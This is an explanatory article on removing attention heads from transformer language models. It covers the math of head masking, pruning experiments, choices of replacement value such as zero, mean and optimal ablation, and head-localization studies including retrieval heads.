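# Removing attention heads from transformers: what it shows about their function, and how it relates to steering

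## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to remove one?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and a whole model has hundreds or thousands. To find out what a head contributes, researchers switch it off in a trained model, which they call ablation, and measure what changes.

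### From text to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers known as an embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of heads, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes an output from the vector and adds it back, rather than overwriting the vector.

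The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and holds the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Later layers take their input from that sum. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

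After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary, which gives one number per token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total. The final vector is a sum, and matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. But transformers also normalise the vector, dividing it by its own standard deviation, and this sum treats that divisor as a constant. Removing one term changes the divisor a little, and so changes the weight of all the other terms.

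The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats. A model that gave that token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and a model that gave it a probability of one has a loss of zero.

### One head, and the sum over heads

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. At that position a head computes a query, q_i = x_i W_Q. For every position j up to and including i it computes a key, k_j = x_j W_K, and a value, v_j = x_j W_V. The three matrices are weights that the model learned in training. The dot product of a query with a key measures how well the two match, and softmax turns these match scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

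a_ij = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d_h )

Here d_h is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream:

head(x)_i = ( Σ_j a_ij v_j ) W_O

Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while values and the output projection determine what it takes from those positions and what it writes. The grid of weights a_ij is the head's attention pattern. Many people looked at this pattern first because it is easy to draw as a heat map.

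The standard description of a layer obscures the fact that makes removal possible. In the original transformer of 2017, the layer lays the averaged values of all its heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. That looks as if the heads were thoroughly mixed. But one can cut the large matrix into blocks, one for each head, and then, as Elhage and colleagues show, the product falls apart into a sum. With r_1, r_2 and so on for the averaged values of heads 1 to H:

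[ r_1, r_2, …, r_H ] W_O = r_1 W_O¹ + r_2 W_O² + … + r_H W_Oᴴ

Each term depends on one head only. Anyone can therefore drop a term and leave the other heads of that layer exactly as they were. (Heads in later layers are another matter, since they read from a stream that has changed.)

A head has to be removed before the output projection. After the projection, every coordinate of the layer's output mixes contributions from all the heads, so setting the first 64 coordinates to zero removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of head 1's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two implementations on a controlled copying task. The two sets of measured head effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. This mistake is easy to make and raises no error, so a published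 head ranking is of little use unless the reader knows whether the heads were zeroed before or after the projection.

### The mask

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch on each term of the sum. They gave head h a mask variable ξ_h that takes the value 1 or 0:

attention output = Σ_h ξ_h · head_h(x)

With every mask set to 1, this is the original model. To ablate head h, we set ξ_h to 0, run the model on the test data and compare its score with the intact model's. Testing every head individually takes one run per head. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it needs 144 runs. LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the other models used in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it needs 512.

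Michel and colleagues consider a head important if the model does significantly worse without it, and redundant *given the rest of the model* if the model does about as well. The test doesn't show how important the head would be if other heads were missing too.

Instead of zero, some researchers substitute the head's average output or its output on a different text. Partly for this reason, researchers disagree about terminology. In *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish ablation, which they say physically removes a component, from methods that replace its activations. Ferrando and colleagues prefer the word "intervention" because, they write, activations "are not actually ablated, but rather replaced". For a zeroed head, the disagreement is only about wording, since adding zero to a sum gives the same result as leaving the term out. For any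 other replacement value, Ferrando and colleagues' description is more accurate.

### A toy example

Suppose a model has one layer, two heads and a residual stream of two numbers. Before the layer, the stream holds (1, 0). Head A adds (2, 1) to it, and head B adds (0, −1). The output depends only on the first coordinate.

| Model | Residual stream after the layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | (3, 0) | 3 |
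| Without A | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Without B | (3, 1) | 3 |

In terms of masks the score is 1 + 2ξ_A. Removing A costs two points, and removing B costs nothing.

To express the same result as a loss, suppose the score is the logit of the correct token and the vocabulary has only one other token, whose logit stays at 0. The intact model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.953, for a loss of 0.049 nats. Removing A lowers the probability to 0.731 and raises the loss to 0.313 nats.

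Head B writes to the stream, even though removing it doesn't change the score. What it writes exactly cancels the 1 that A put in the second coordinate, but the score isn't read from that coordinate. If it were, the intact model would score 0 and the model without B would score 1. The ablation therefore shows only that B makes no difference to this score on this input. The example is also simpler than a real transformer because it has no later layers whose output could change when A is removed.

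### Masking, deleting and retraining

The model still computes a masked head's queries, keys and values, but the mask discards the result. Resetting the mask to 1 restores the original model exactly, so a researcher can run the same sentence through both versions and attribute any difference in the output to that one head.

Engineers who want a smaller or faster model delete the head's weights instead. This produces the same outputs as masking the head, but without the head's computation. When Michel and colleagues deleted half the heads of BERT, a language model from 2018, it processed up to 17.5% more examples per second with large batches of input, but only 1.9% more with one example at a time.

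Retraining a model after removing a head adjusts the remaining weights, and another part of the network may take over the head's function. A good score after retraining therefore shows that a network of this kind can learn the task without the head, but not that the original model could do the task without it. Michel and colleagues removed heads at test time and left all other weights unchanged, and "removal" means that here unless retraining is mentioned.

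*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls zeroing a head "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout, in which biologists disable a gene and observe what goes wrong in the organism. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists link a damaged brain region to the behaviour that suffers. The lesion is arguably the closer match. A standard knockout mouse develops without the gene from the start and may compensate for its absence, which resembles retraining a model without the head. When researchers mask a head in a finished model, the remaining weights were all formed with that head present. Unlike a knockout or a lesion, masking can be undone immediately and the trial repeated on the same model.

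### Why the attention pattern is not enough

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not whether it picks up anything there. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that put most of their weight on a default token when no other token matches their query. The value vector at that token is small, so the head writes almost nothing, even though the heat map shows strong attention there. The pattern also doesn't show whether any later computation uses what the head wrote. In the toy example, the score would still be 3 without head B, however sharp its pattern was.

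Researchers have disputed since 2019 how far attention weights explain a model's behaviour. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers built on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. For one negative film review, the trained weights favoured the word "waste"; Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights of trained classifiers and found that attention predicts importance only noisily. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend that way. They also argued that attention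 could supply *an* explanation without supplying the only one. When they trained whole models to attend differently, the resulting weights diverged less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. On some of the datasets, attention hardly mattered. For one set of news articles, uniform weights scored 0.960 and learned ones 0.964. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but it shows only that attention could be an explanation, not that it is a reliable one. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, most of this work concerned classifiers with a single attention mechanism, not transformers with hundreds of heads. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) still treats the matter as open, and avoids it by replacing heads with short programs and measuring what the model then does.

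Ablating a head tests whether the model's output on particular inputs would have been different without it. An attention pattern can't show this, because it records a single run and the test compares two. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) present head removal as the outcome of the attention dispute, a move from observing correlations to testing causes. The history was probably less orderly, since Michel and colleagues wanted to know what a model gains from having many heads and whether it could run with fewer. Still, Kadem and Zheng sensibly recommend using attention patterns to form a guess about what a head does, then removing the head to find out whether the model depends on it.

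### Removal and steering

Activation engineering, also called activation steering, means changing a model's activations (the vectors it computes while it runs) to control its output. The weights stay fixed, and a typical method adds a precomputed vector to the residual stream.

Removing a head seems to fit that description. In the toy model, removing head A has the same effect on the stream as adding the vector (−2, −1). *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term "activation engineering", notes that ablating heads can be viewed as an example of it, but says that ablation is mainly used to interpret models, not to steer them. People mostly add vectors to change what the model writes, for instance to turn a hateful sentence into a loving one, and mostly remove heads to learn what the heads were for. Both methods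 change the same vectors at the same stage of the computation, and it is not obvious why one came to be used for control and the other for explanation.

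## How many heads can a trained transformer lose?

Michel and colleagues applied their masks to two trained models. The first translates English into French. Its encoder processes the English sentence, its decoder generates the French one, and it has three kinds of attention: within the English sentence (encoder self-attention), within the French generated so far (decoder self-attention), and from the French to the English (encoder-decoder attention). Each kind has 96 heads, 16 in each of 6 layers. The second model is BERT, which has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. They fine-tuned it to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They scored BERT by accuracy and the translations by BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The intact translation model scored 36.05.

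### One head at a time

Masking the 96 encoder self-attention heads one at a time changed BLEU significantly in only 8 cases, and in 4 of those the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points. At the significance threshold of p < 0.01, about one of the 96 tests would be significant by chance. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed one at a time with little effect on accuracy.

Michel and colleagues also reduced one layer at a time to its single best head, leaving the other layers intact. In BERT, this never lowered performance significantly, and the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points. Most layers of the translation model also worked with one head, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the total. This layer gives the decoder its last access to the English sentence, which may be why it needs several heads.

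Picking the best head and scoring it on the same sentences makes the result look better than it is. When Michel and colleagues picked the head on one dataset and scored it on another, BERT's layers still performed well, but half of the translation model's layers now scored significantly worse, with a drop of 18.89 for the last encoder-decoder layer.

They also repeated the single removals on text from other domains. For both models, the effect of removing a head on one dataset correlated with its effect on the other at above 0.5, and they concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important. That seems too strong, because at a correlation of 0.5 the effects on one dataset account for only a quarter of the variance in the effects on the other. A head's rank on one kind of text is therefore a rough guide to its rank on another.

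### A score for every head from one pass

BERT's 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, which is too many to test. Michel and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of removing each head, ranked the heads by that estimate, and removed them in that order.

Write L(ξ_h) for the loss on one text as a function of head h's mask, with all other masks at 1. Removing the head changes the loss by L(0) − L(1). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss curve with its tangent at ξ_h = 1, the intact model:

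L(0) ≈ L(1) − ∂L/∂ξ_h

The estimated change is therefore −∂L/∂ξ_h. The mask affects the model only through the product ξ_h · head_h(x), so by the chain rule

∂L/∂ξ_h = head_h(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂head_h(x)

This is the dot product of what the head wrote with the direction in which writing more would raise the loss. The forward pass supplies the head's output, and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, supplies the gradients for all heads at once. The importance score is the average size of this quantity over many texts:

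I_h = average over x of | head_h(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂head_h(x) |

Without the absolute value, a head that helps on half the texts and hurts on the other half would score close to zero. Michel and colleagues found that taking the absolute value was crucial. They also divided the scores in each layer by the square root of the sum of their squares.

The toy model from the previous section shows how inaccurate the tangent estimate can be. Its score was 1 + 2ξ_A, and the loss is ln(1 + e^−score). At ξ_A = 1 the derivative is −2 × (1 − 0.953), or about −0.095, which predicts that removing head A will raise the loss by 0.095 nats. The true rise was 0.265. The estimate is too low because the intact model is already confident, so its loss curve is nearly flat at that point and steepens as the score falls. For head B, the estimate is zero, which is correct.

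A ranking can still be correct despite such errors if they affect all heads alike, but the gradient score isn't the best available. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) compared it with another ranking on the same sentence-pair task, where guessing among the three answers would give 33% accuracy. With only 10% of heads left, accuracy was about 40% using the gradient ranking and about 60% using the other.

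### Many heads together

Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole network in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. On three other tasks, they could remove 50% to 60% of BERT's heads without a noticeable drop.

They also tried removing heads in order of their measured single-removal effects, but this worked less well than using the gradient score. The measured effect is exact when only that head is removed, but it is a poor guide to the effect of removing the head after fifty others are already gone.

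The translation model also tolerated the loss of self-attention heads better than the loss of encoder-decoder heads. It still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, but removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads caused a catastrophic drop in performance.

Engineers care about these figures because heads take up memory and time. In both models, attention accounts for roughly a third of all parameters. The 17.5% gain in BERT's speed mentioned earlier came from deleting half its heads, somewhat more than the 40% it could lose without harm on this task. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports that pruning only 20% of GPT-2's heads raised throughput by 22% and reduced arithmetic operations by 18%. The 18% is hard to believe for the whole model, since attention is only part of its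 computation, so it may refer to the attention layers alone. The paper also found that removing a random 20% of heads raised perplexity (*e* to the power of the average loss) by 34%. At removal rates up to about 12%, choosing heads at random sometimes worked as well as the careful ranking, or better.

Importance becomes concentrated in some heads during training, fairly early but not at once. Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German-to-English model and repeated the pruning after each pass through the training data. After the first and second passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, whichever heads those were. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of heads while the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU score. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a similar surplus of heads in a simplified mathematical model of attention, where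 a layer needs about one head for each hidden feature in the data and the rest can be removed.

### Learning which heads to keep

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, worked on the same question at the same time, also with translation models, but let training decide which heads should go. They multiplied each head's output by a gate g_h between 0 and 1 and added a penalty for open gates:

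total loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. The number of open gates changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. Voita and colleagues therefore sampled each gate during training from a distribution that can produce exactly 0 and exactly 1, and trained the probabilities. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed.

They pruned the 48-head encoder of a trained English-to-Russian model, keeping the decoder's weights fixed so that it couldn't take over the lost functions. The pruned model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on news text with 10 encoder heads left, and within 0.25 BLEU on film subtitles with 4.

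Voita and colleagues could describe the attention patterns of most of the surviving heads. Positional heads put their largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than guessing from the typical distance between such words would. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest word in the sentence. With 17 of its 48 heads left, the encoder still had all three kinds.

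Voita's encoder lost almost 80% of its heads, against about 20% for Michel's translation model. Most of the gap probably comes from retraining, though the models and the parts pruned also differed. Michel and colleagues didn't retrain, so they measured what the existing model could do without a head, while Voita and colleagues measured how few heads a retrained version of the model needs. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) draws this distinction and warns that if the heads change much during retraining, the surviving heads no longer match the original ones one for one, and their roles tell us little about the original model. Voita and colleagues saw some of this change, as positional heads also began to track grammatical relations when other heads were removed.

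They also trained small models from scratch, each with the same number of heads per layer as one of the pruned models. These did worse than the pruned models. For example, the most heavily pruned news model scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 28.41 for the one trained from scratch and 29.6 for the full model. Extra heads seem to help a model learn the task even when the trained model can do without them.

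### Why a removable head may still have a function

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, 2019) ran both kinds of experiment on a model that summarises news articles. Some of its heads looked specialised, including one that focused on place names. Yet removing a single head made no significant difference to ROUGE-1, a measure of the words shared with a human summary, except when it was the one head specifically trained to copy words from the article.

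Baan and colleagues used Voita's gates to prune 34 of 64 heads, and ROUGE-1 hardly changed, from 38.76 to 38.67. When they then removed the remaining heads one at a time, six caused significant drops. Most of the six attended to neighbouring positions. This shows why their earlier results didn't justify the conclusion that even heads that seem to do an interpretable job "do not affect model performance".

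The simplest explanation is duplication. Suppose heads C and D each add 3 to the logit of the correct token, which would otherwise be 0, and the only rival token has a logit of 2. The model picks the correct token by 6 to 2. It still does so by 3 to 2 if either head is removed, but it picks the wrong token if both are. Judged by accuracy alone, each head would look redundant, although the model needs at least one of them to get the right answer. Loss is more sensitive here, rising from 0.018 nats to 0.313 when one head is removed and to 2.127 when both are.

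This also means that the results of removing heads one at a time can't be added up. Even if each of 88 heads is harmless to remove alone, removing all 88 together may not be. Whichever of C and D is removed first will look useless. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head, even if no other head duplicated it beforehand.

A head may also appear unimportant because few test examples require it. If few of the thousand summaries depended on a place name, the place-name head could do little to improve the average score, and ROUGE-1 counts a wrong city as only one wrong word. But this head's clear attention pattern was poor evidence of its importance, because the gates also removed it in the pruning experiment, and a second model that Baan and colleagues trained from a different random start never developed such a head.

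### The same question in larger models

BERT and the 2019 translation models are very small by current standards. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They used the gradient score because removing the heads one at a time would have taken thousands of runs per task. Average accuracy on 14 question-answering and language-understanding tasks changed little until about 70% of the heads had been removed. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model may have been undertrained, in which case much of the surplus would be specific to OPT rather than typical of large models.

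Arithmetic reasoning is far more fragile. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, pruned four models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that solve school mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. Accuracy held at first, then fell steeply to half its original value after the loss of only 12% to 15% of heads. A written solution has many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer, whereas many of the OPT tasks require choosing between given answers. That may explain much of the contrast, although the models also differ in size and training.

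Mishra also found that the ranking depends heavily on which tokens the loss covers. Such a model has usually stated its answer in its reasoning before it gives the final answer, so the loss on the answer tokens is almost zero and barely distinguishes one head from another. With the same number of heads removed, the two smaller models were 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points less accurate when heads were ranked by this loss than when they were ranked by the loss on the reasoning. The results for the larger models were inconclusive. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which prunes heads to stop models from reciting their training text, likewise found that the choice of heads matters as much as the number.

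The number of heads a trained transformer can lose depends on the task, on how the heads are ranked, and on whether the rest of the model is allowed to adjust.

### Finding the few heads that one ability needs

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the few heads whose removal damages one ability but spares the others. The direct method is a greedy search that tries removing each head in turn, keeps the most damaging removal, and repeats. Finding five heads this way in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, takes 5,120 evaluations of the model.

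Their method removes heads in random groups instead. Compressed sensing is a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements, and it works if nearly all the numbers are close to zero. Here the numbers are the effects of the heads on one task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 or more random masks, each of which switches off a small share of the heads, typically 1% to 5%. Balance them so that every head is off about equally often.
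2. Run the model under each mask on a sample of the task, 100 problems for mathematics or code, and record the accuracy.
3. Find the set of head effects that best explains those accuracies, with a penalty that pushes most effects to zero.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative effects and remove them together.

The third step is a Lasso regression. With M masks, let y_i be the accuracy under mask i, let Φ_ij be 1 if mask i removes head j and 0 otherwise, and let β_0 stand for the accuracy of the intact model. The effects x_j are the ones that minimise

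(1/2M) Σ_i ( y_i − β_0 − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j )² + λ Σ_j |x_j|

For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks, each turning off 2% of the model's 1,024 heads, or about 20. Each head was therefore off in only about two masks. A hundred measurements can identify a handful of large effects, but in general they can't determine the effects of all 1,024 heads.

The formula assumes that the effects of heads add up, and heads like C and D break that assumption. Two particular heads are both off in only 2% × 2% = 0.04% of such masks, so the method almost never tests the effect of removing both. It is suited to finding heads that have no substitute.

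Bair and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models. The table gives the change in percentage points after they removed the top five heads for school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or for short programming tasks (MBPP). "General" is the average change on four broad benchmarks after the same removal.

| Model | Heads | Mathematics | General | Code | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
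| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |

Removing five random heads lowers Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score by only about 6 points, so the choice of heads matters. Removing the heads found using GSM8K also cut its accuracy on a separate set of plain arithmetic questions by 60.2 points. Two heads accounted for most of the drop on GSM8K. Earlier research on arithmetic in the same model had already identified both, finding that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This agreement between two quite different methods is the best evidence that the search finds heads with a real role in arithmetic.

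The rest of the list is less reliable. With 100 masks, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five heads that single removals identify, and with 300 masks it recovered about half. Bair and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that larger models localise abilities more strongly. The claim roughly holds for mathematics and code in the Llama models. Among the Qwen models, however, the smallest lost the most code performance, and the 7B model lost far more mathematics performance than the 14B.

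The small losses on general tasks also need qualifying, because Bair and colleagues filtered out "universal" heads, whose removal damages many abilities at once, before measuring how specific the remaining heads were. The search found universal heads in five of the six models. Most heads in these newer models may be dispensable one at a time, but a few clearly aren't. Removing just one universal head, in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, lowered scores by 81.3 points in mathematics and 37.9 on the general benchmarks, and the model began repeating sentences. In the 2019 experiments, removing a single encoder head never lowered the translation model's score by more than about half a BLEU point.

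When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model did the task badly. So the five mathematics heads are necessary for mathematics, but they don't form a self-contained module, because much of the computation happens elsewhere in the model.

Some abilities were only weakly localised in particular heads. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, removing the top five biology heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing a single head lowered the scores in all three subjects to about 25%, which is chance level. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice general-knowledge exam, to about chance, but left most other tasks nearly unchanged. Bair and colleagues suspect that this head handles the question format and has little to do with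 biology or chemistry.

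## What should stand in for the removed head's output?

Setting a head's output to zero leaves its term out of the sum, but this can raise the loss even when the output carries no information about the text. Training fitted the later layers to what the head usually writes, which is rarely zero. Suppose a head writes nearly the same vector on every text. Later layers may depend on that vector, as they might on any constant in the residual stream. If they do, zeroing the head raises the loss, just as it would for a head that picks out something useful.

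A second prompt for the toy model shows how this can happen. Head A writes (2, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 1) on the new one, and everything else stays the same. Head B adds (0, −1) both times, so the second coordinate of the finished stream is always 0. Zeroing head A changes that coordinate to −1, a value the intact model never produces. Nothing in the toy model reads the coordinate, but a later layer in a real transformer might, and it would not have been trained on that value.

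*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a head's output can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of information the head carried about the text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model process the text as if it were a different text, or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows what the head contributed, but an ablation measures both together. Most alternatives to replacing the output with zero are meant to limit spoofing.

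### Five kinds of replacement

Let a(x) be the head's output on text x, and let M(x, v) be the model's output on x when the vector v replaces a(x). X′ is another text drawn at random from the same task, and E is the average over such texts.

| Ablation | Output of the ablated model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | How does the model do with this term missing from the sum? |
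| Mean | M(x, E[a(X′)]) | How much depends on the way the head's output varies between texts? |
| Resample | M(x, a(X′)) | What happens if the head's output belongs to some other text? |
| Counterfactual | M(x, a(π(x))) | How much depends on the detail in which x and π(x) differ? |
| Optimal | M(x, a*) | How well could the model do with no information from this head? |

In counterfactual ablation, π(x) is a near-copy of x with the relevant detail changed, for instance the same sentence with other names in it. This is activation patching, used here to take information away. In optimal ablation, a* is the constant vector that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's:

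a* = argmin over v of E[ L( M(X, v), M(X) ) ]

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the text the model is reading. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition. Counterfactual ablation doesn't, because the counterfactual text π(x) shares most of its words with the original text x, so the replacement can contain information about those words.

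The mean depends on the texts used to compute it. If every prompt is an arithmetic problem and a head marks each one as arithmetic, its mean output still contains that mark, so mean ablation doesn't remove it. Mean ablation can also produce a vector that the head never writes, because if the head's outputs fall into two distinct groups, their mean may lie between them. Resampling avoids this second problem by using only real outputs, but those outputs may conflict with the rest of the residual stream.

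When engineers delete a head, replacing its output with zero leaves nothing in its place, while replacing it with the mean leaves a fixed vector that is added to the stream, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). Either way, deleting the head removes 4 · d · d_h weights, where d is the width of the stream and d_h is the width of the head. In the smallest GPT-2, d = 768 and d_h = 64, so this removes 196,608 weights per head, and keeping the mean requires storing only 768 numbers.

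### The toy example with two prompts

The score is still the first coordinate of the stream. Head A's mean output over the two prompts is (1.5, 1).

| Head A's output | Score on first prompt | Score on second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3 | 2 |
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Its output on the other prompt | 2 | 3 |

On the first prompt, zero ablation lowers the score by 2 points and mean ablation lowers it by 0.5. Head A's output is the sum of its mean and a deviation, (2, 1) = (1.5, 1) + (0.5, 0). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The mean accounts for the other 1.5 points, which head A adds to the score on every prompt. An engineer who wants to delete the head without replacing it needs to know the full 2-point drop. For someone who wants to know what the head does with the text, 0.5 is the better figure, because a fixed vector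 could supply the other 1.5 points without any attention.

Zero and mean ablation give both prompts the same score, since only head A's output distinguishes the prompts. Swapping head A's outputs between the prompts also swaps their scores. But the swap isn't a total ablation, because with only two prompts, anyone who knows the outputs were swapped can tell from the replacement which prompt the model was given.

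Mean ablation lowers one score by 0.5 and raises the other by 0.5, so the average score doesn't change and head A looks useless. Li and Janson avoid this by comparing the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's on each text, so a change in either direction counts. A common measure of the difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Averaged over the two prompts, it is 0.118 nats for zero ablation and 0.0091 for mean ablation. The optimal constant, whose first coordinate is about 1.40, lowers it to 0.0087. This constant barely improves on the mean because the toy model has no later layers to disrupt.

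### What the optimal constant shows in a real model

No formula gives a* for a real transformer. Li and Janson start from the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed and changing only the replacement vector. In theory, no total ablation can do less damage than a*. The average loss under a random replacement is the average of the losses of many constants, and none of those can be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any loss under zero, mean or resample ablation beyond the loss under a* must therefore come from spoofing.

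They measured the extra loss in the smallest GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". For counterfactual ablation, they used the same sentence with other random names. They ablated each attention head and each feed-forward block separately and ranked the components by the resulting loss.

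| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation produced about nine times the optimal loss, and mean ablation about three times. By Li and Janson's argument, spoofing accounts for 89% of the loss under zero ablation and 67% of the loss under mean ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so the distortion varies between components.

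The correlations use counterfactual ablation as the standard. Li and Janson consider it the best of the older methods when a suitable near-copy of the prompt exists, but it tests only whether a component carries the names. These figures also come from one task in one small model. Gradient descent can also choose a vector that the head would never write. A small optimal loss shows that the model can do without the head's information when a well-chosen constant replaces its output, but this is weak evidence of how the model would perform if the head were simply deleted.

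The choice of replacement matters more when researchers ablate most of the model at once. They do this to test a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is supposed to perform a task on its own. When Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task, the best loss with optimal ablation was 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

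Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under the older replacements, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Much of the manual circuit's apparent failure was probably due to what replaced everything outside it.

### Retrieval heads

Some of the most cited results on removing heads come from experiments that interfere with a head's attention instead of replacing its output directly. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy facts out of long texts. They used the Needle-in-a-Haystack test, hiding a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asking the model a question that only this sentence answers. One needle named the best activity in San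 Francisco, which was having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out.

As the model writes its answer, a head scores a hit on a needle token if its largest attention weight falls on that token just as the model generates it. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies in this way:

retrieval score = (needle tokens copied by the head) / (tokens in the needle)

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1, and only about 3% to 6% of heads in each model they tested qualified. Scores in a fine-tuned model correlated above 0.8 with those in its base model, so the same heads seem to do the copying after fine-tuning. Scores in unrelated models didn't correlate, as expected, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

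The score is based on attention patterns alone, so it needs a causal test. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. With more than 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, Wu and colleagues report accuracy below 50%. The models still wrote fluent sentences, but their answers, one of which recommended going to the beach, were incomplete or invented.

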